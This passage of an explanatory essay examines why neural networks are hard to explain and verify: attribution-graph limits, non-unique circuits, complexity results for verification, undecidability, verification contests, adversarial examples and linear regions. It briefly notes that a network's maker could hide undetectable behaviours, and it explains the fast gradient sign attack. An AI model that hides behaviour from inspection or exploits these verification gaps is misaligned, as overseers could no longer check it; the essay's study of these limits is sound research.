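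Some of the failures come from freezing attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. (In simpler models, researchers have shown that attention picks out the word that followed "Aunt" the first time.) Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

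In other cases, error nodes dominate the trace. When a user scrambled the spelling and capitalization of a request for malware, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal had started.

A successful explanation also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues say that a practised reader can sometimes spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, but that interventions take additional time. In a summary, Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains a single token, so at one to two hours per token, a thousand-token answer would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours if researchers analysed every token separately.

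Researchers also have to train the transcoder, though only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Recording a trace takes little computing time by comparison.

### Several explanations for one output

A more basic objection is that a successful explanation may not be the only one that passes the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for alternative explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

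They first deleted units and connections in every possible combination. In 85 cases the remaining circuit still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR. For each algorithm, they searched the network for activations that behaved like its intermediate steps, even when values were swapped in from other runs. Both algorithms had perfect scores, and the search found 159 ways to fit them to the network. XOR has only four possible inputs, and even tracing all four would not single out one explanation.

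As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may differ from language models. They also consider the reply that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the network. That reply is reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know why the network gave a certain answer, if two explanations both work but give different reasons.

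Many rival explanations of an output pass only because the tests are too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't decide between them. Suppose X is 1 and we force A to 0. The circuit with only A gives 0, while the real network still gives 1 because of B. Forcing B to 0 rules out the circuit with only B in the same way. Only the circuit with both units passes both tests, and it is the correct description.

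The interventions on the Dallas prompt are tests of this kind. They rule out some rival explanations, including that the model had only memorised the answer, but they can't rule out all of them, because researchers can try only some interventions and can't search every possible circuit in a large model.

Work on larger models supports parts of both positions. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a proof that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. Connections can be selected in so many ways that some selections are bound to produce nearly the same output values, and small differences do not change the winning answer if it has a clear lead. The proof shows that alternatives exist, but not how common they are for a particular answer.

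*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured this in pre-trained language models from three families, by testing every subset of selected groups of neurons. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, which is somewhat reassuring about questions like the Dallas one. But setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with ones from other inputs. The explanation therefore depended on the choice of comparison, as it does with the baseline for integrated gradients.

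Some of the alternatives may be parts of one correct account. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that several pathways in Meta's Llama 2 7B produce the answer at the same time, as A and B do in the small example. On the Dallas prompt, the two-step route and the shortcut both contributed, so an explanation that mentions only one is incomplete but not wrong. This doesn't cover every case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that defensible choices by the analyst led to different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

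The trace itself is still unambiguous. In a given run, the network did one particular set of calculations, and every rival explanation has to fit them. Ambiguity arises when people shorten the trace into something they can understand, because they have to decide what to leave out.

### What a graph for one prompt leaves out

A graph for one prompt also leaves out most of the network. Only 235 of the 30 million features are active on an average token of Haiku's text, and the graph omits the rest, even when their inactivity is part of the explanation.

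Haiku has features, active by default, that lead it to say it can't answer a question. When a question mentions somebody well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress these default features and the model answers. A standard graph shows the route to "basketball" but omits the suppressed features, so it doesn't show why the model did not decline. Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

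The labels can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, although on any one prompt it would have been natural to label a feature as the one that promotes "during". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about translation into Spanish. If every doctor in a set of sentences is a man, a neuron that leads to the masculine article might respond to doctors or to men. Traces of those sentences can't show which, but a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor could.

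A graph of 57 + 39 shows how the model added those two numbers but does not directly show how it adds in general. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which are logs of what a program did on one run. Other researchers examined many additions together and found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs split this structure into separate features for particular combinations of digits. Experiments have to test whether such partial explanations can still predict new outputs.

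An obvious remedy, which Ameisen and colleagues tried, is to study the transcoder's weights directly, since they are the same for every prompt. Apart from the effects of attention, the connection between two features is a fixed number, which they calculate by multiplying the earlier feature's output weights by the later feature's input weights. But many of the largest numbers link features that are never active together on ordinary text, so these connections have no effect there. They arise because millions of features are represented in the same vectors.

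To filter them out, the researchers rescaled each connection according to how often and how strongly the two features were active together in a large sample of text. Many more of the top connections then made sense. However, the filter handles suppression badly, because a feature that reliably keeps another one inactive is rarely active at the same time. The filter also depends on the sample, so it discounts any connection between features that never occurred together there. If an unusual message to a chatbot activated both features, their connection could affect the reply, even though it would not have appeared important in the graphs of earlier conversations or in the filtered weights.

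## The computing cost of checking one input and of checking all inputs

Checking whether one input has a given property takes a single run of the network, but the question of whether any such input exists covers every permitted input. Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size, which allows an exact comparison of the two tasks.

### Four classes of problem

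An algorithm takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Running a network on a given input takes polynomial time, since the work per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. When an algorithm takes exponential time, adding a single variable to the problem can double the work.

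NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may take far longer. The existence question, whether some message makes the chatbot reveal its password, is in NP when messages and replies have a limited length. Any such message is a proof, and an algorithm can check it by running the chatbot on it.

coNP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" answer has a short proof. "Is the chatbot safe on every message?" is in coNP because one message that makes it leak proves the answer is no, but a safe chatbot may have no short proof of its safety.

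#P, pronounced "sharp P", is a class of counting problems, in which one has to find out how many such proofs exist. Counting the messages that cause a leak is a problem of this kind. When every permitted message is equally likely, the count gives the exact answer to the frequency question.

A problem is NP-hard if one can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them, including many scheduling and routing problems. Nobody has found such a method despite decades of work on these problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. But nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so the hardness results below depend on that conjecture or on similar ones.

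### A logical formula turned into a network

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the existence question for ReLU networks is NP-complete. They did so by turning logical formulas from 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem, into networks. Each formula has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each joining three variables, or their negations, with "or". The problem is to find out whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

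Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. The clause "a or b or not c" then becomes:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

If at least one of the three parts is true, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause has the value 1. If all three are false, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause has the value 0. The ReLU is needed because a clause should count only once, and a plain sum would give 2 or 3 when several parts are true.

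The network adds up the values of its m clauses. Katz and colleagues require this sum to equal m. One more unit, ReLU(sum − (m − 1)), checks the same condition by outputting 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise.

Take a formula with four variables and three clauses, and the assignment a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, d = 0:

| Clause | Number inside the ReLU | After ReLU | Value of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
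| a or b or not c | 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| not a or c or d | 1 − 1 − 1 − 0 = −1 | 0 | 1 |
| not b or not c or not d | 1 − 1 − 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | 1 |

The values add up to 2, so the output is ReLU(2 − 2) = 0. The trace also shows that this is because the first clause is false. If we change a to 1, the first clause becomes true and the other two stay true, so the sum is 3 and the output is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. That assignment is a short proof that the formula can be satisfied.

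Four variables have only 16 assignments, and a person could try them all. With 100 variables there are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. But the network stays small. A formula with 430 clauses needs only 431 ReLU units, and a laptop could trace any single assignment in a fraction of a second. Deciding whether any of the 2^100 assignments makes this network output 1 is the same problem as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied. A quick way to decide this for every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

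The same construction applies to counting. Each clause in the small example rules out two of the 16 assignments, with no overlap, so the network outputs 1 on 10 of them, a frequency of 62.5%. In general, the exact frequency over equally likely binary inputs gives the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) list counting problems of this kind as #P-complete for networks with hidden layers. Finding the exact count is at least as hard as answering the existence question, because the count also shows whether any assignment satisfies the formula. Approximating the frequency can take much less computation.

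### Inputs other than 0 and 1

Real networks accept any number as an input, which leaves a gap in the proof. If every variable is ½, every negated variable is also ½, so the three parts of each clause add up to 1½ and the clause counts as true. Every formula would then appear satisfiable.

Katz and colleagues tried to close the loophole with extra units that compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input x, where ε is a very small number. They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that only inputs close to 0 or 1 would meet this condition. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the claim is wrong. At x = ½ both terms are zero, so the input passes, and in fact every input from 0 to 1 passes. Their replacement is:

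ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

This equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1; at ½, for example, it is −½. Katz and colleagues had fixed the same fault differently in a later version of their article.

The other half of the proof also had a gap. To show that the existence question is in NP, Katz and colleagues offered the input itself as the short proof. But a real number can have endlessly many digits, and they gave no reason to think that whenever a suitable input exists, one with few enough digits does too. Sälzer and Lange used a different short proof, a list of which ReLUs are active (passing on a positive number) and which output zero. Once this list is fixed, the rest of the network is linear. Linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions, can then find a suitable input in polynomial time or show that the list allows none. They also recovered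 the fact missing from the original proof.

A network with k ReLUs has at most 2^k patterns of activity, and each pattern takes polynomial time to check. Checking all inputs therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, so having infinitely many inputs is not what makes the problem hard. The ten-weight network applies ReLU four times per run, so at most 16 patterns cover every possible pair of numbers.

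The problem remains NP-hard under many other simplifications. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases all come from three values, one negative, one positive and zero. Their proof that the problem is in NP covers any activation function made of straight segments, but many language models use smooth curves. For those models, the existence question is still in NP if prompts and replies have limited length and the arithmetic has limited precision, because a suitable prompt is then a short proof that one exists.

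### Explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model

Running a forward pass on one input is computationally easy, but answering a question about all inputs can be hard. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Pérez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the approach of measuring how interpretable a type of model is by how much computation an explanation takes. Bassan and colleagues extended this approach from single predictions to whole models and found that explaining one output is not always easier than explaining the whole model.

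The analysis covers models with binary inputs, called features, and a binary output. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the same output, whatever values the others take. A feature is necessary if every sufficient set contains it, and redundant if every sufficient set stays sufficient without it. These definitions are local, meaning they concern one input. The global versions require the same condition to hold for every input.

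Suppose a model has three features and computes "a or b", ignoring c. On the input a = 1, b = 0, feature a is necessary, because changing it changes the output. When a and b are both 1, neither is necessary, because either one is sufficient alone. Feature a is still not redundant on that input, because the set {a} is sufficient and the empty set is not. Feature c is redundant on every input.

Bassan and colleagues prove that a feature is locally necessary exactly when changing it alone changes the output, so two forward passes are enough to check it. Checking global necessity is coNP-complete, since the feature must be necessary for every input. This agrees with the simple view that whole models are harder to explain than single predictions.

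Redundancy, by contrast, appears harder to check for one input than for all inputs. A feature is globally redundant exactly when changing it would not change the output on any input, so one counterexample proves that it isn't. Showing that a feature is redundant for one prediction requires considering every set of features that might be sufficient, and checking whether a single set is sufficient is already coNP-complete for these networks. Local redundancy belongs to Π₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in coNP given a machine that could answer any NP question instantly. Most computer scientists believe that this class includes problems harder than any in NP or coNP.

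The full results for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks with one or more hidden layers, are mixed. (Σ₂ᵖ is the counterpart of Π₂ᵖ in which "yes" answers have the proofs.)

| Problem | For one prediction | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Is this feature necessary? | P | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
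| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| In what share of cases does the output stay the same if these features are fixed? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The global versions can be easier because a model has only one minimal set of features that is sufficient for all its predictions, while a single prediction can have many minimal sufficient sets. Suppose a model takes a majority vote of 21 binary features, and all of them are 1 on one input. Any 11 features guarantee that result, so the prediction has 352,716 minimal sufficient sets. The whole model has only one, the set of all 21, because each feature decides the vote on some input.

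Whether it is harder to check one input or all inputs also depends on the type of model. In a network with no hidden layers, finding the smallest sufficient set for one prediction takes polynomial time, but finding it for all inputs is coNP-complete. In a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, the problem is NP-complete for one prediction and takes polynomial time for all inputs.

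These results matter for the second premise of the original claim, that a trace explains the output. Recording a trace takes little computation because it involves no other inputs. But finding which features guaranteed an output requires considering inputs that never occurred, and finding the smallest such set of features appears to be harder than the existence question itself. The computation needed grows with the number of other possibilities the explanation has to cover, and a question about a past output can cover as many as a forecast. However, the definitions are strict because they count every combination of features, including ones that would never occur in practice. An engineer might accept an explanation that holds for nearly all realistic inputs.

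Researchers who look for circuits inside a network face a similar problem. Running a candidate circuit on one input takes a forward pass, but a network with n units has 2^n subsets that might be the circuit, so researchers use heuristics (methods with no guarantee of success) to choose among them. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, address concerns about these heuristics. Earlier, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that understanding circuits in neural networks remains computationally hard even when many other obstacles are removed, and that accepting an approximate answer does not avoid the difficulty. Full access to a network's activations therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the circuit they want, although these proofs, like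 the others, concern the worst case.

### Text of unlimited length

A single forward pass always ends, because the network carries out a fixed list of operations. But text generation can run forever without a length limit, because the model might never produce the token that ends the reply.

No method can determine, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and the problem is now called the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. One could then write a program D that takes another program's code and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own code. D runs forever if H's output is "stops" and stops if H's output is "runs forever". When D is given its own code, H is wrong whichever output it gives, so H cannot exist.

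Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. No single method can determine for every program whether it has such a property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. One example is printing a certain password on at least one input.

These theorems apply only to an idealised language model, one that can carry out any program described in its prompt and has unlimited time and unlimited text to use as memory. For such a model, no method can determine for every prompt whether the model will ever print the password.

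Real models do not meet these conditions. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Under greedy decoding, the next token depends only on what is in the window, and there are finitely many possible windows. The text must therefore either end or reach a window that has occurred before, after which it repeats forever. In principle, someone could run the model until one of these happened, though this might take far longer than anyone could wait. Most services also limit the length of a reply, so every run on them ends.

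Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out an answer for a particular network, because it shows only that no single method works for all programs. A few lines of algebra settled whether the ten-weight network ever errs, and the theorem allows for a similar argument about a larger one. For real systems, the amount of computation required is therefore a more relevant obstacle than undecidability.

### Whether shortcuts exist

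The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that prediction may also be hard because many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find their state after many steps with much less work than running every step. His usual examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a simple rule determines each new row from the one before.

Some of these have shortcuts. In the automaton called Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from one black cell, the pattern follows Pascal's triangle, with black cells where the numbers are odd. Comparing about 30 binary digits of the row number with those of a cell's position gives the colour of a cell in row one billion, without calculating the rows in between. No comparable shortcut is known for Rule 30, which is about as simple but produces a pattern that looks random. Nobody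 has proved that none exists, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling a question of this kind about the automaton.

For a 2024 essay on machine learning, Wolfram trained very simple systems similar to cellular automata to perform small tasks. He argued that training puts together pieces of irreducible computation that happen to give the right results, much as a builder fits irregular stones into a wall. If he is right, people should not generally expect a short account of how a trained network works or a quick way to calculate what it will do.

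The claim that there is no shortcut to running a network is a conjecture. It matters less for one known input, because a single forward pass is feasible. It would matter more for questions about many inputs if people had to run each one separately, but proofs about whole regions of inputs already exist for some trained networks.

Exact prediction may also be harder than the prediction people need. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot will reveal a password doesn't need to predict every word of the reply. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that, for some cellular automata, grouping the cells into blocks makes it possible to predict the large-scale pattern with a simpler rule. They did this even for an automaton that can carry out any computation.

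A small language model can predict some of a large model's output with much less computation than the large model uses. In speculative decoding, the small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. This saves time because the small model often proposes the tokens the large one would have chosen, though it isn't reliable enough to replace the large model.

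### What formal verification can do

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, no method is fast on every ReLU network. But the networks in the proof encode arbitrary logical formulas, and training may never produce anything like the hardest of them. Even 3-SAT is often manageable in practice, and solvers for logical formulas routinely settle industrial problems with many thousands of variables, far too many to try every assignment.

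Formal verification, which aims to prove that a program meets a precise requirement, directly tests how hard trained networks are to check. Most tools use bounds so that they don't have to consider inputs one at a time. Suppose we give the ten-weight network, with ARC's cleaner weights, a first number between 2 and 4 and a second number between 5 and 6. After the first number, one unit's weighted sum is between 2 and 4 and the other's is between −4 and −2, so the first unit must be active and the second must be zero. After the second number, the sums are between 1 and 4 and between −4 and −1. The first logit is therefore at least 1 and the second is at most −1, which proves that the network is correct on all of the infinitely many pairs in these ranges.

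If the first number had ranged from −1 to 1, either unit might have been active, and a verifier might have had to check the negative and positive cases separately. Each such split can double the work, so a network with 300 ReLUs could require checking 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

Katz and colleagues tested their method, Reluplex, on 45 networks of that size, each with 300 ReLUs, from an early prototype of a system that warns drones of possible collisions. Reluplex extends a standard algorithm for linear programming. It searches for an input that violates the requirement, temporarily allowing some ReLU rules to be broken and correcting the violations as it goes. It splits a ReLU into two cases only when necessary, and many ReLUs turned out not to matter to the search. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far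 enough away. Earlier tools of this kind could handle only very small networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

Verifiers have since moved on to much larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The networks ranged in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the contest, finding a violation in 1,082 and proving that there was none in the other 1,493.

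The largest network was an image classifier called VGG-16. The smallest Llama 3 model has about 58 times as many parameters. VGG-16 appeared only in the extended part of the contest, and its inclusion doesn't mean the tools could solve hard problems about it. The next largest networks, with 67 and 68 million parameters, had only two and five inputs. The image classifiers in the main part that took 3,072 inputs had at most 3.8 million parameters.

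One set of problems involved transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Its two image classifiers had two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, had cut down the design because transformers are difficult to verify, and the models classified only about 60% of test images correctly. Contestants had 100 seconds per problem to determine whether changing each colour value by at most 1/255 could change the classification.

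That requirement, like most, covers only inputs close to one known input. A proof of it covers a vast number of images, but they all look almost the same. One set of problems in the contest did cover the whole range of permitted states, using networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

The problems closest to a chatbot concerned classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. One of them had to recognise when a user was asking whether the chatbot was a robot. A separate language model turned each sentence into a vector, and the verifier had to prove that the classifier gave the right answer throughout a box containing the vectors of many rephrasings. The proof covered only the classifier, not the language model that produced the vectors, and it didn't show that every possible rephrasing would fall inside the box.

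*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, and notes that in many cases the method needs no splits. But it still cites the 300-ReLU collision networks as the sign that the technique could work on real-world systems.

Even a correct proof may not hold on the hardware that runs the network. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a requirement on one machine and met it on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. The competition's organisers therefore published two sets of results, one of which allowed a tolerance of one millionth. Some tools also gave incorrect or unsupported results. Under the strict rules, NeuralSAT, which came second, had five, and a tool that relied partly on sampling had 55.

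The contest also showed that networks with the same behaviour can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. One team used a program called ReluSplitter to rewrite networks so that they computed the same function but had more ReLUs that could be either active or zero, which made verification harder. Other teams trained networks with methods meant to make verification easier, so a developer who plans to verify a network can prepare for it during training.

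Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network's maker could hide behaviours in it that someone with full access to its weights might not find.

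## What high dimension does to prediction

People often say that networks are hard to predict because they are high-dimensional. They may mean that a network accepts a vast number of inputs, that each input consists of many numbers (its coordinates), or that the network has many weights. These properties affect prediction differently, and having many weights can make some predictions easier.

### Too many prompts to test

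A language model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens has 151,936^20 possible 20-token prompts, or about 4 × 10^103. A computer that had tested a billion prompts per second since the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, would have tested about 4 × 10^26, or one in every 10^77. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but they still matter to the existence question because an attacker can send gibberish.

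Prediction may still be possible even though this rules out testing every input. A calculator that adds two 20-digit numbers accepts about 10^40 pairs, but we can predict every sum because one rule covers them all, as the algebra did for the ten-weight network.

Without such a rule, people usually test some inputs and assume the network will treat similar ones the same way. This assumption can fail badly when each input has many coordinates.

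### Small changes that add up

Consider a single unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, without a ReLU. Let m be the average size of its weights, ignoring their signs, and suppose somebody changes every input by a small amount e, up or down. If each change has the same sign as its weight, every change raises the sum, and the total effect is:

e × m × n

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel out. The average effect is zero, and its typical size, when all the weights are about equally large, is:

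e × m × √n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, since each pixel has red, green and blue values. Suppose m = 0.01 and e = 0.004, where e is about one step on the usual 256-level scale if the values run from 0 to 1. The aligned change moves the sum by about 6, while a random one typically moves it by about 0.016. Both changes are equally faint to the eye, but the aligned one has 388 times the effect. With 100 coordinates, the ratio would be 10.

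Random testing would almost certainly miss the aligned change. If the weights are equal in size, the probability that random signs achieve even half the aligned effect is below one in 10^8,000, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers. An engineer could try a billion random changes and never see the sum move by more than 0.15. This would show that random changes rarely cause a large movement, but not that the unit is stable under every small change. If she had the weights, she could find the aligned change immediately from their signs.

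*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this argument to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that a network gives a wrong answer. The paper argues that networks make these errors because they behave too much like the linear unit above, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Its simplest test used a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the most damaging direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read digits altered by this amount.

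In a network with hidden layers, the signs of the weights do not directly give the most damaging direction. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated it from the gradient of the loss, which here measures the network's error:

change = e × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the input)

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass. When the method changed each pixel by 0.25, a network with hidden layers misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

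To make networks resist these changes, they also included altered images in the training data, which reduced the error rate on altered digits to 17.9%. Training on images with random changes to each pixel left it at 86.2%, as we would expect from the calculation above, since random changes hardly affect the sums.

The linear explanation is probably incomplete. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that attacks work better when they take many small gradient steps than when they take one large step. If a network were nearly linear, the gradient's direction would hardly change between steps, and the extra steps would help little. They report that researchers still do not agree on why adversarial examples exist.

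### How robust image classifiers are in 2026

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly even after the most damaging change of a permitted size. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images the network classifies correctly under all of them. The true figure may be lower, because a better attack might cause more errors.

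CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and attacks on it are usually limited to changing each coordinate by at most 8/255. Salvatore and colleagues report that a standard network classified 94.78% of the unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. A 2023 network built to resist attacks reached a robust accuracy of 71.07%, so it still fails on at least 28.9% of the images, either before or after a change that people would barely notice.

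Salvatore and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness to the enormous variety of images that a network confidently places in each class. To sample this variety, they started from random noise and adjusted it with the gradient until the network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They then calculated the participation ratio of the resulting images:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

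Here each λ is the variance of the images along one of their main directions of variation. If the images vary equally in d directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is d. For the standard network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real photographs of one class it was about 10. Most of the images the network confidently classified as cats looked like noise.

In a comparison of 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower ratios, down to about 250. As the ratio rose, the squared distance from the search's starting point to a confident example fell from about 600 towards zero. The average squared distance between two random images of this size is 512.

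However, the two measurements are not independent. The searches start from noise that varies in all directions, so if they move only a short way, their end points will vary in nearly all directions too. A high ratio may therefore largely reflect how close confident examples are to every starting point. The correlation also doesn't prove that lowering the ratio would make a network robust. Even so, the experiments show that a short path leads from a typical random image to a confident classification in an ordinary network. Paths from photographs were slightly shorter.

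Salvatore and colleagues conjecture that language models have a similar weakness, with exponentially many gibberish prompts that make a given next token likely. The arithmetic for images does not carry over directly, because an attacker who types text has to replace whole tokens and cannot change one by 0.004.

### Whether adversarial examples are unavoidable

Some researchers argue that high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier that sometimes errs. Their arguments rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all points lie close to any set that contains a reasonable share of them.

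1. Each of an input's n coordinates is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical input then has length √n, which is 388 for an image with 150,528 coordinates.
2. The classifier errs on 1% of inputs.
3. Among all the shapes that this 1% could have, the one that stays furthest from other inputs is everything beyond a flat boundary. Mathematicians have proved this, and the result is called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality.
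4. To leave 1% of inputs beyond it, the boundary must lie 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. Distance to the boundary depends on only one direction, in which inputs have a standard deviation of 1 however large n is. Half of all inputs are therefore within 2.33 of an error, and 99% are within 4.65.

A distance of 4.65 is only 1.2% of 388, so a relatively tiny change would turn almost any input into an error. This holds regardless of how the classifier works. Better training would hardly help, because reducing the error rate to one in a million would only increase the distance from 4.65 to about 7.1.

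The premise about the data is disputed. Images with independent random coordinates look like television static, but photographs vary in far fewer ways. Salvatore and colleagues estimate the number at about 20. With 20 coordinates, the same argument would give a typical input length of about 4.5. A change of 4.65 would then be larger than the typical input, so it would be no surprise that it could cause an error.

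The argument covers only inputs drawn from the assumed distribution, so it gives no reason to expect an error nearby when an attacker can make changes that no real photograph would contain. Whether there is one depends on how the network treats unrealistic images, and training can affect this, as the rise from 0% to 71.07% suggests. People also see these high-dimensional images, and the changes that fool networks generally don't fool people. This is weaker evidence, since nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's visual system and search for changes that would fool them.

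### Linear regions

The trace of (3, 5) gave a formula that holds for every input that activates the same hidden units. These inputs form an activation region. If a network has few such regions, a small number of traces might describe the network completely.

N hidden units allow at most 2^N patterns of activity, so the number of regions can be very large. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues proved in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) that, with suitable weights, the number grows exponentially with the number of layers. Their construction uses layers that fold their input. For example, a layer that computes the absolute value sends −2 and 2 to the same number, so any regions that later layers create among the positive numbers are repeated among the negative ones. Each further fold multiplies the copies. For a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32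 units, the upper limit is 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28, regions. Their formula guarantees that some choice of weights gives at least 34,668,544.

Trained networks have far fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, trained a network of exactly this shape to memorise random labels for random points, a task for which having many regions should help. The network started with about 4,608 regions, or 96²/2, and the number stayed within a small multiple of that. In a companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), they counted regions along straight lines through the input space and found about as many as the network had units, both before and after training. They also showed that the folding constructions are fragile. A network with 3n + 4 units can produce a zigzag with 2^n teeth, but adding a little random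 noise to its weights removes most of them.

These low counts apply to networks with one or two inputs, or to lines and flat slices through a larger input space. The number of regions in the full space can still be enormous. With 96 units and images of 784 pixels, the bound Hanin and Rolnick prove is again 2^96, and even a single layer of 96 units with random weights would divide the space into all 2^96 regions. High input dimension alone makes it impossible to go through the regions one by one, even in a shallow network.

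Regions can also be very small. Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N during training, so the formula from one trace is exact only for very similar inputs. It may remain a good approximation for some distance beyond the boundary, because a unit's value is zero when it switches on or off, so the output does not jump.

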